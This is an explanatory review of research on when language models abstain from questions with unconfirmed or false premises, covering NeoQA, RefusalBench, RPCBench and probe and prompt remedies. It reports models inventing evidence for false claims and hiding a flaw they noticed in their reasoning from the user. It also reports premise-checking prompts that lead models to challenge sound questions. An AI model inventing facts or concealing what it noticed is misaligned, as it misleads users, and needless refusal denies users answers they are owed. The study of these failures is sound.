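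Recall ranged from almost perfect on some datasets to almost zero on others, and larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall. In the NeoQA results, too, bigger models did not always abstain more.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models with versions that other developers had trained further for reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had made them more accurate. One of them, s1.1, was built from Qwen2.5 32B, which also abstained less on NeoQA's altered questions when told to reason step by step. Giving s1.1 more time to reason made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt before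 a definite final answer.

Two pairs of models, both from early 2025, are limited evidence for a general rule. The researchers also varied how long o1 reasoned, with mixed results. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model without much loss of precision, the share of a model's abstentions that are correct.

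*TIAR* (2026) reports a later test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, on parts of AbstentionBench. The model abstained on every question whose answer nobody knows, on 62.3% of those with underspecified context, and on 55.6% of those with a false premise. The false-premise figures may rest on very few questions, since 55.6% is five in nine and the precision for the same questions, 83.3%, is five in six. The order of difficulty is still plausible, because questions that nobody can answer are easy to recognize, while a false premise is hidden in a question that otherwise looks normal.

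### News questions with altered details

The closest recent evidence from widely used products is about real news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from BBC articles published the same day and gave them to chatbots that could search the web. In part of the study, they changed a detail in questions about the United States and Canada, such as who did something or when. They asked each of four chatbots 100 of these questions and added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

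On unaltered questions from the same days, the four chatbots were right between 88% and 96% of the time. On the altered ones, the results were:

| Chatbot | Final answer correct | Noticed the altered premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5's 19% is barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. The chatbots also rank differently in the two columns. Claude noticed the problem in 78 questions but gave the correct final answer in only 46, so in at least 32 cases it pointed out the altered detail and then chose a wrong option.

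Suzgun and colleagues define a correct final answer in two ways. In their main text, an answer is correct if the chatbot rejects the premise or recovers the true facts despite it, but in a chart caption, it is correct if the chatbot abstains. Under the caption's definition, the 19% to 70% would be abstention rates and could be compared with NeoQA's. Under the main text's definition, they would also include cases in which a chatbot found the right facts without noticing the error.

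They call all the altered details false premises, but this is less clear for the two examples they print. One asks what percentage of a policy plan the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gives 53% but attributes it to another organization, the Center for Progressive Reform. The Heritage Foundation may have published its own estimate. The other asks how a sheriff described six avalanche survivors, but the article describes the nine victims. She may have described the survivors too. The article alone neither confirms nor rules out either premise, and the same is true of the premise in NeoQA's question about exploitative labor practices.

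The study is therefore more relevant to uncertain specificity than its labels suggest. It shows that chatbots in use in early 2026 often accepted a plausible wrong detail, but it doesn't give a separate rate for unconfirmed details. The chatbots could also search other pages, which might confirm or refute a detail that the original article left open. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive because they come from four days of English questions with errors the researchers designed.

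The multiple-choice format probably overstates how well the chatbots do. In a separate check on unaltered questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

### Caution and discrimination in late 2026

Much more recent models still differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in October 2026 on 194 questions from Arctic research. Each question had two versions. One offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the correct one, so abstaining was the only right choice. Each model answered both versions three times.

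| Model | Abstained, correct answer offered | Abstained, correct answer removed | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
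| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on half of the questions with no correct option, but it abstained nearly as often when the correct option was there.

These models had no source text, so the test measures knowledge rather than reading. A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain on both versions, although Wilcox and colleagues count this as a mistake when the correct option is present. In NeoQA, the articles contain the answer to every parent question, so abstaining on one is a mistake. No expert checked the Arctic questions, and some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

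The comparison still helps in interpreting an ADTScore. Applying the same formula to the Arctic results gives ChatGPT Astra about 47 and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra about 3. Most of that gap comes from how often the two models abstain at all, since removing the correct answer raises their abstention rates by amounts that differ by less than 10 points. For uncertain specificity questions, the equivalent measure would be the abstention rate on the altered questions minus the rate on their parent questions. NeoQA already pairs these questions, so anyone who runs it on a new model could report both rates beside the ADTScore without extra work.

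## Telling an unknowable detail from a false premise

A model's abstention rate measures how often it rejects altered questions, but not whether it rejects them for the right reason. The best reply to the question that credits Liana Frey's session to somebody else is a correction, while the best reply to the one that adds guided meditation is that the articles don't settle whether that detail is true. NeoQA gives full marks for "Unanswerable" in both cases, so a model that wrongly concluded that the articles rule out meditation would still get the point.

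Glockner and colleagues used multiple choice for two reasons. Grading free text would have required another language model, which is expensive. A question may also have more than one reasonable reading, so a free-text answer could be right and still differ from the answer key. Both are good reasons to offer a fixed list, but it could have included separate options for a contradicted premise and an unconfirmed one.

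### Equal scores, different errors

The counts below are invented. Two models each reply in free text to 300 questions, 100 for each state of the detail. "Corrected" means a reply that the detail is false, and "abstained" means a reply that the articles don't settle whether the detail is true.

| State of the detail | A answered | A corrected | A abstained | B answered | B corrected | B abstained |
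|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Refuted | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Open | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 5 |

In NeoQA's format, "corrected" and "abstained" both become "Unanswerable". If all the answers given to confirmed questions are right, each model scores 80% on answerable items and 50% on unanswerable ones, which gives an ADTScore of 61.5. Each model also scores 40% on open details.

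But Model A gives the right kind of reply to 35 of the 100 open details, and Model B to only 5. When Model B rejects a detail, it nearly always calls it false. That is the correct reply for refuted details, so Model B looks slightly better than Model A on those.

Model B's mistake is usually more harmful. When Model A abstains on a refuted detail, the user misses a correction that the articles could have supplied, but when Model B "corrects" an open detail, it makes a claim that the articles don't support. With real news, the detail may well be true, in which case the user comes away with a false belief. A model that can't distinguish the two cases can say, as Kim and colleagues recommended, that it could not verify the premise, which is true in both.

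NeoQA could separate unknowable details from false premises by replacing "Unanswerable" with two options: "The articles contradict something in the question" and "The articles don't confirm something the question needs". The second would also suit the insufficient-evidence questions. Each question's type label already indicates the right option, but these labels are less reliable than the current answer key. No annotator sorted the questions by type, and the question about the certification program's cost is labeled false-premise although the articles neither confirm nor contradict its premise. Someone would first have to check the labels against the articles the model receives, because removing articles can turn a contradicted detail into an unconfirmed one.

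### When answering is cooperative

A defender of the models could object that answering is often right, because people constantly accept things they can't check. If a colleague says she is late because her cat was sick, nobody asks for proof that she has a cat. David Lewis argued in 1979 that when a remark requires a presupposition nobody has made yet, the presupposition normally takes effect at once, within certain limits. On this view, a model given the meditation question takes the user's word that there was meditation and answers the rest. Its answer is then a conditional claim that if the session included guided meditation, the meditation was meant to address the player's worries about another injury.

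This defense works for the meditation question, where the detail is part of a description and the parent question's answer would still be correct if the detail were true. It fails for the labor question, because the parent question's answer doesn't follow even with the premise added.

Instructions further weaken the case for excusing a model that accepts an unverified detail. People accommodate a speaker because they assume that the speaker knows. Someone who asks about a real document may have learned the detail elsewhere, but Glockner and colleagues define the task as answering from the articles alone and abstaining if an assumption can't be verified. If the prompt makes this clear, the usual reason for accommodation no longer applies. In the trials used to choose prompts, changing the prompt more than doubled Qwen2.5 32B's abstention on uncertain specificity questions, so clearer instructions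 may have stopped some accommodation.

However, the same prompt change also raised the model's abstention on false-premise questions, from 39.4% to 70.2%. Accommodation can't explain why the model had accepted those details, since a cooperative reader doesn't accept details that the articles contradict.

The main experiment tests this more directly. If models were accommodating, they would accept open details and reject refuted ones, so they would abstain far more often on false-premise questions. The largest gap in abstention rates was about 12 points, and GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 15% of both types. Qwen2.5 32B, which had one of the largest gaps, still answered 61% of the false-premise questions. Some of those questions, like the one about cost, may really have open premises. But if the model had rejected every refuted detail, about five in six of the false-premise questions would have to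 be mislabeled to explain its result. Accommodation may explain some answers, but most look like a failure to check the premise.

Even where accommodation is reasonable, a direct answer can mislead, because it normally implies accepting what the question takes for granted. A user who is told the purpose of "the session that repeatedly included guided meditation" may conclude that the articles mention meditation, and repeat the detail as if it had a source.

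A model can avoid this problem by answering the parent question and adding that the articles don't confirm the detail, though multiple choice doesn't allow this reply. The user gets all the relevant information in the articles and learns which part of the question they don't support.

A scoring rule that rewards this reply is easy to exploit, though, because a model could add "the articles may not confirm every detail" to every answer. A fair test would require the warning to name the unconfirmed detail, and would include unaltered questions to catch unwarranted warnings.

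### "No" and "Unknown" as separate rulings

The party game "turtle soup" uses nearly the same three states. Players hear a short, strange scenario and work out the hidden story by asking yes-or-no questions. *What to Ask Next?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects 400 of these puzzles in Chinese and adds English translations, for 800 in total. One copy of a model asks up to 30 questions, and another copy, which knows the hidden story, must reply "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". If the killer in the story wore a red coat, the second copy should reply "Yes" if asked whether the coat was red and "No" if asked whether it was blue.

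"Unknown" is broader than "open" because it also covers facts that don't matter to the mystery, so it can be the right ruling even when the story confirms the detail. The "No" about the blue coat also depends on the assumption that the killer wore only one coat.

The published scores measure how well the questioner reconstructed the story, so they don't show how accurate the rulings were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.8% and Qwen3-32B 48.1%, while experienced human players scored at least 67.9% in every genre. Zhou and colleagues believe wrong rulings account for part of the gap. In one puzzle, the narrator promises to bring help to coworkers trapped in a desert but fails, and they die. When the questioner asked whether the broken promise had directly harmed them, the model that had the story ruled "No". In the table of invented counts, this mistake would go in the "confirmed" row under "corrected".

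A researcher could apply the same rulings to NeoQA by turning each added detail into a direct question, such as "Did the session repeatedly include guided meditation?" If a model rules "Unknown" on the direct question and still answers the original one, it can recognize that a detail is unknown but doesn't check when the question assumes it.

Results from another benchmark suggest that this would be common. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names, such as the "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of web text. On average, six widely used models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a smaller set of invented terms, the figures were 6.3% and 41.6%. The models had no text to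 check, and an invented event is a bigger assumption than one added detail, but the wording of the question still made a large difference to whether they challenged its premise.

### Making models give a reason for refusing

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to give a reason when it declines to answer. The team, which includes two of NeoQA's researchers, started with answerable questions and their source texts, and had language models add a flaw to each pair by following one of 176 instructions. The flaws fall into six categories, each with its own refusal code: ambiguity, contradictory facts, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction. Flaws have three strengths, and models should still answer questions with the mildest kind.

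Every item needed unanimous approval from the models that checked it. A human expert then reviewed 180 items from each of the two finished sets and accepted 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several. The sets contain 1,600 and 1,506 items. This is how models responded on average:

| Correct response | Documents | Answered | Said "false premise" | Said "missing information" | Gave another reason |
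|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | One | 4.3% | 53.2% | 40.2% | 2.2% |
| False premise | Several | 11.9% | 53.3% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Missing information | One | 11.5% | 0.1% | 88.1% | 0.3% |
| Missing information | Several | 56.9% | 1.4% | 28.7% | 12.9% |
| Answer | One | 65.7% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Answer | Several | 54.1% | 12.4% | 21.8% | 11.7% |

A single "Unanswerable" option doesn't measure whether models abstain for the right reason. In the first row, models answered only 4.3% of the false-premise questions with one document, so NeoQA's scoring would have given them about 96%, but they gave the right reason only 53.2% of the time.

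Models labeled false-premise questions "missing information" 40.2% of the time, but almost never made the opposite mistake. This looks more like Model A's caution than Model B's tendency to call things false. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an uncertain specificity question contains a doubtful claim that a model could call false, and a question with missing information doesn't. Models also rejected 8.8% of the answerable single-document questions and 12.4% of the answerable multi-document questions as having a false premise, so they do make unfounded corrections.

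Some of the 40.2% may not be mistakes. Muhamed and colleagues define a false premise as one that the text contradicts, but they illustrate it with a question about a nonexistent "Mars division". If a text just doesn't mention such a division, the division could still exist, so "missing information" is the better reason.

None of the six categories fits a detail that the question adds and the text leaves open. The category with the closest name is "wrong level of detail", which covers questions that request something too specific or too general without asserting anything. Its example asks for a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries. With one document, models gave the intended code for only 7.6% of these questions and called 81.9% of them "missing information", which is also a fair description.

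Noticing that a question is flawed and identifying the flaw turned out to be separate skills. On the set with one document, GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. When it refused, it gave the right reason 54.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on this set, giving the right refusal code for 73.0% of the flawed questions, but it fell to 36.1% with several documents. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are less useful now than the test's method of separating the reasons for refusal.

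### Unsupported requests with clean controls

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) separates contradicted premises from unsupported ones. It contains 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, along with unaltered controls. The model sees a record of the user's history and the available items. An "inconsistent" request conflicts with that record or contradicts itself. An "unsupported" request relies on something the record can't establish, such as a book's font being larger than 12 points when the catalog doesn't list font sizes.

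A model doesn't receive a list of options or a hint that anything is wrong. Three language models judge whether its reply notices the fault, explains it and handles it well. These are averages for the 11 models tested, along with how often human graders agreed with the judges about the handling:

| Fault in the request | Noticed | Replies with outside or invented facts | Agreement on handling |
|---|---|---|---|
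| Underspecified | 10.0% | 15.2% | 84.3% |
| Inconsistent | 62.9% | 11.4% | 75.6% |
| Unsupported | 76.8% | 17.9% | 42.3% |
| Beyond the system's limits | 67.2% | 6.6% | 83.3% |

Models noticed unsupported premises more often than inconsistent ones, but most models on NeoQA did better with refuted details than open ones. The kind of record may explain the difference. A catalog has a fixed set of fields, so a missing field stands out. NeoQA's articles describe Frey's session in ordinary prose, so a reader has to notice that none of them mentions meditation. Irrelevant information also made the faults harder to handle in RPCBench. Removing it from 400 records raised the combined score for noticing, explaining and handling the fault from 0.53 to 0.67.

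As a control, the benchmark pairs each flawed request with a clean one that differs only by the inserted fault. Across 400 pairs, the models objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and 0.55% of the clean ones. General caution can't explain a difference of 49 points. Language models wrote the clean requests to be answerable from the record, which made them unusually tidy, so real requests would probably cause more false alarms.

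Chen and colleagues' benchmark also accepts a conditional answer or a repaired request, which NeoQA excludes, alongside asking for clarification and refusing. But the human graders and the automatic judges agreed on how well the model handled an unsupported request only 42.3% of the time, far less than for any other fault, although they agreed 95.5% of the time on whether it had noticed the unsupported premise.

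The researchers could read the reasoning of seven of the models. The published counts imply that when these models' final replies didn't point out an unsupported premise, their reasoning had identified it at least 85% of the time. This supports the accommodation defense more than the NeoQA results do, because the models may have noticed the problem and gone along with the user anyway, though without telling the user. Across all 11 models, however, 17.9% of replies to unsupported requests also contained outside or invented facts, which goes well beyond accepting a premise for the sake of argument.

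### Judging replies in free text

Separating corrections from abstentions in free text requires a judge, usually another language model, and the judge's instructions can change the result completely. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave 300 general questions to three small models and labeled the 900 answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false detail. Two people independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90.3% of them.

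Language models then judged all 900 answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicted or didn't support. Another prompt stated that being absent from the reference is different from being contradicted by it, and told the judge to accept correct additions.

| Judge | Good answers rejected, first → second prompt | Hallucinations missed, first → second prompt |
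|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

GPT-5.4 rejected about three quarters of the 499 good answers under the first prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts changed much less between prompts, apparently because it had already interpreted the first one more leniently. Llama 3 8B became too lenient under the second prompt and missed most of the hallucinations. A further experiment with GPT-5 mini showed that the rule itself caused the difference in results. Making the first prompt more structured or the second one shorter had no detectable effect.

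Neither prompt is sufficient for questions about a given text. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support from the text is often the right standard for such tasks. But suppose a model replies, "The session did not include guided meditation." The articles neither support nor contradict this, and no outside source could show that it is false, because the events are invented. A judge using the second prompt would accept this unfounded correction. A judge using the first would reject it, but would give the same label to a reply that the articles contradict. The judge needs separate labels for supported, contradicted and unsupported claims.

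An entailment model that only tests for support can't provide them. Valjakka and colleagues tried one similar to the model that checked NeoQA's articles, and it rejected 468 of the 499 good answers.

The judge also has to check what a response says after declining to answer. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 PhantomBench responses that counted as abstentions. In 23 of them, the model added specific claims about related things, and 11 of those responses (17.2% of the 64) contained false or invented information. Mistral 7B, for instance, said that the "Delta Air train crash" wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. With only 64 responses, the true share of abstentions containing such information could plausibly be from 10% to 28%.

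Some abstentions also accept the premise. Jung and Gonen found replies that declined to give a date or place but still assumed that the thing existed. This was most common with real, well-known concepts, for which the assumption is correct. The same kind of assumption would be a mistake with an open detail. For example, a model that replies that the articles don't explain why Frey used guided meditation is assuming that Frey used it.

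A judge could avoid these problems by recording how a reply treats the added detail separately from whether it answers. Applied to the meditation question, that would give these verdicts:

| Reply | Treatment of the detail | Does it decline to answer? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session was meant to address her worries about another injury. | Accepts it | No | Wrong |
| The session did not include guided meditation. | Denies it | Yes | Wrong |
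| The articles don't explain why Frey used guided meditation. | Accepts it | Yes | Wrong |
| The articles don't mention guided meditation. | Leaves it open | Yes | Right |
| The session was meant to address her worries about another injury, but the articles don't mention guided meditation. | Leaves it open | No | Right |
| The articles don't mention guided meditation, but Frey taught breathing exercises. | Leaves it open | Yes | Wrong, because it invents a fact |

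A judge that recorded only whether the model declined to answer would get four of these six wrong. The fifth verdict is the most open to dispute, and the low agreement on unsupported requests in RPCBench suggests that graders would need to settle it before they start grading. They could then label a sample of replies by hand, compare the automatic judge's verdicts with those labels, and report the results separately for refuted and open details.

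## Why models answer anyway, and what has been tried

Models may check a question mainly when they lack something they need to answer it. Madiraju tested this with problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math exercises. Each question included one premise the problem didn't support.

In one example, the problem implies that Jones has 14 items but gives no price. One version of the question is, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" The other version replaces the birthplace with the claim that Jones sells each item for $3. The problem supports neither premise, but only the price helps with the calculation. When given the birthplace, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42, without mentioning that the price came only from the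 question.

### Premises that a model can use

Madiraju used 150 items in each of four conditions. The premise either supplied a usable number or didn't, and it concerned either a person in the problem or somebody the problem never mentions. Four open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, answered every version. A program searched each reply for a statement that the question had no answer ("flagged") and for an answer ("answered"). Some replies contained both. These are the rates for premises about a person in the problem:

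| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

In all four conditions, when a question's premise was usable rather than useless, the models flagged the question 8 to 30 points less often and answered it 9 to 37 points more often. Every difference was statistically significant. In both families, the larger model had a smaller gap in flagging, but every model still had one.

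The experiment shows that models often notice when a number is missing, but can fail to notice when the problem supplies an unsupported number instead. The high flagging rates for useless premises don't show that models check those premises. A problem without a price has no answer regardless of where Jones was born, and the model pointed out the missing price, not the unsupported birthplace.

Madiraju also compared questions that ask for a missing fact with questions that assert it, this time using Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0 as well as math problems. One question asks how many settlements the Normans controlled, which the passage doesn't report. The other version assumes that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asks for the total population. On the passages, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 94.7% of the questions that asked for the fact but only 52.7% of those that asserted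 it.

The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% of both versions of the passages. Madiraju considers these results uninformative because the rates are close to the maximum, but the predicted effect is a decrease, and high rates leave plenty of room for one. The effect therefore appeared on passages in only one of the three models, although it appeared on math problems in all three.

Another limit, which Madiraju acknowledges, is that the models had no instruction to reject premises introduced in the question. Answering $42 can be reasonable conditional thinking, much like accommodation in conversation. But that doesn't explain why some replies claimed that "the passage states" a premise that appeared only in the question, or why Gemma-4-E2B accepted numbers it could have proved wrong. When Madiraju changed a number midway through a worked solution, the model reached the correct answer 22.5%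 of the time, compared with 77.5% when the number was missing.

The added detail in an uncertain specificity question is usually useless in Madiraju's sense. For example, knowing that Liana Frey's session included guided meditation doesn't help determine its purpose. But the math problem can't be answered without a price, while the articles about Frey contain the answer to the parent question, and Glockner and colleagues keep that answer among the options. If models check because information is missing, little in the meditation question would make them check.

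Models should do somewhat better on the labor question, which the articles don't answer. The same reasoning fits NeoQA's finding that models abstained least when only the bridge fact was missing.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B. It flagged 74% of Madiraju's questions with usable premises but abstained on only 22% of NeoQA's uncertain specificity questions. The comparison is loose because NeoQA also has dozens of articles and a multiple-choice format. A better test, which Madiraju's design doesn't include, would use math problems that do state the price and add the unsupported birthplace.

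### How strongly a question assumes a claim

Models also become more agreeable when a question treats a claim as settled. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests of increasing strength. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, the requests do the following:

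- **Level 0:** ask whether the claim is true.
- **Level 1:** mention having heard the claim and ask for more information.
- **Level 2:** call the claim widely accepted and ask for further evidence.
- **Level 3:** ask for help writing an article that confirms it.
- **Level 4:** demand a comprehensive report confirming it.

A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim. The table gives the share of false claims that models disagreed with when using their reasoning mode:

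| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini (medium reasoning) | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 77.9% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 60.7% |
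| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

The last two levels are writing tasks, so a model may produce a one-sided article because the user asked for one. Levels 0 to 2 give a cleaner comparison, and accuracy still fell by 8 to 15 points between them.

Over the same three levels, accuracy on true claims rose by 6 to 14 points. The models agreed more with whatever the user assumed, but had not become worse at judging claims overall. For GPT-OSS 20B, the gains on true claims nearly offset the losses on false ones, and its accuracy on all claims fell from 70.6% to 69.7%.

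The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In about 12% of the failures, nearly all at the two strongest levels, the model invented evidence outright.

These claims are false rather than unverified, and the models judged them from memory instead of from a text. The claim is also the main subject of the request, even at level 2. In the meditation question, the detail is an aside in a question about something else, which may make it even easier to accept. These results don't show how large that effect would be.

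### Signals inside the model

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still contain internal signs that the question is flawed. Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a question has an answer.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, did this with three models and three sets of questions about given texts. They scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the prompts didn't hint that some questions had no answer, the models' replies scored 6 to 46 out of 100 at identifying the unanswerable ones. Probes trained on 800 examples scored 76 to 90 with the same prompts.

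The models also used this information to some extent. When the researchers took one model and removed the pattern that the probe relied on, the model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) came closer to NeoQA's setting in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. One of their four datasets, RepLiQA, contains questions about documents that people wrote for it and that don't appear on the web. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states over unanswerable questions, did the same for answerable ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then scored each question by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

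When the directions came from the same dataset, the method identified about 83% of unanswerable questions. On datasets it had not learned from, its accuracy on these questions fell by 7 points on average, compared with 30 points for an ordinary trained probe. The direction therefore seems to capture something general about missing answers.

The researchers found that 26% of the failures they examined had wrong labels. In 24% of the cases labeled answerable, the passage contained the answer but didn't connect it to the situation in the question. Uncertain specificity questions are designed to create much the same difficulty, so a direction learned from simpler missing answers might not detect them well.

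#### Confidence is a poor substitute

Many systems decide when to abstain by measuring the model's confidence in its answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that this confidence mostly reflects whether the answer is correct, rather than whether the question is answerable. In five models, confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers to answerable questions as for answers to unanswerable ones.

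Wagner used AUROC to measure how well a score separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. AUROC is the probability that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The questions came from SelfAware and CREPE. SelfAware combines ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. CREPE contains real questions from Reddit, some of which have false presuppositions.

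| What predicts the problem | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| The words in the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

The third row gives reason for caution about the fourth. On SelfAware, a simple classifier using only the words in each question, and no language model, reached 0.87. Philosophical questions use different vocabulary from factual ones, so a probe can do well by recognizing the topic. On CREPE, where both groups come from the same forum and use similar words, the hidden-state signal is much weaker, and its score of 0.75 means it ranks one pair in four in the wrong order.

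It still does better than anything Wagner obtained from the models' answers. When asked directly whether a CREPE question's premises were sound, four models scored 0.64 to 0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

In a further test on one small model, Wagner asked ordinary factual questions about invented and real countries. The model's confidence separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was lower for unfamiliar names. This wouldn't help with NeoQA, where the answerable questions are also about invented people, so an unfamiliar name doesn't indicate whether a detail is open.

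Misplaced confidence also occurs in a much newer model. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 medical exam questions in September 2026. The correct option for 162 of them was "I don't know or cannot answer", and the model chose it 14 times. It made 237 errors in total, and in 180 of them it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%. Since 148 of the errors were on questions it should have declined and only 89 were on the others, at least 91 of the confident errors were on questions it should have declined. The questions test medical knowledge without a source text, so these results are weak evidence of how well the model would check an article.

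None of these studies tests unconfirmed details in fiction. NeoQA's parent questions and their altered versions would suit such a test, because each pair differs by only a few words. A researcher would still have to rule out clues such as length before concluding that a probe had detected the unconfirmed detail.

The two-step questions may also make it harder to get models to abstain. *Dr. No* (2026), a study mainly of models that read images as well as text, used internal features to make models abstain. This worked less well on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, probably because the missing link becomes apparent only after the model has combined the steps, and the researchers took the features from just before it started to answer.

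### Prompts that ask for a check

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that a question may have no answer. When Slobodkin and colleagues added such a hint, F1 for identifying unanswerable questions rose by as much as 80 points. But answer F1 on answerable questions fell by 8.3 points on average, because the models also declined some they could have answered.

Explicitly asking a model to check a question's premises can make it challenge many sound questions too. Wagner tested Llama-3.1-8B on 240 questions from CREPE, half of which had a false premise. With an ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of the false premises. When a second prompt asked it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the questions with false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. In challenging one sound question, it wrongly claimed that the ointment Neosporin is not an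 antibiotic.

The prompt mainly made the model object more often and did little to help it tell false premises from sound ones. Qwen2.5 7B was even worse at this, challenging 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones.

Wagner then used a hidden-state probe to decide which prompt each question should get. The 35% of questions that looked most doubtful got the premise-checking prompt, and the rest got the ordinary one. Choosing 35% at random served as a comparison:

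| Who gets the premise-checking prompt | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen: false premises challenged | Qwen: sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe prevented most false challenges, but the models missed more than half of the false premises. Their corrections were also often poor. When Llama challenged a false premise, an automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed only 53% of its objections, though some of the rest were probably right but worded differently.

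#### Most questions are sound

Half of Wagner's test questions had false premises, far more than in ordinary use. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labeled 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%.

At Llama's rates, if 13% of questions had false premises and every question got the premise-checking prompt, only about 16% of Llama's challenges would be justified. With the probe, about 31% would be justified, so most would still be unfounded.

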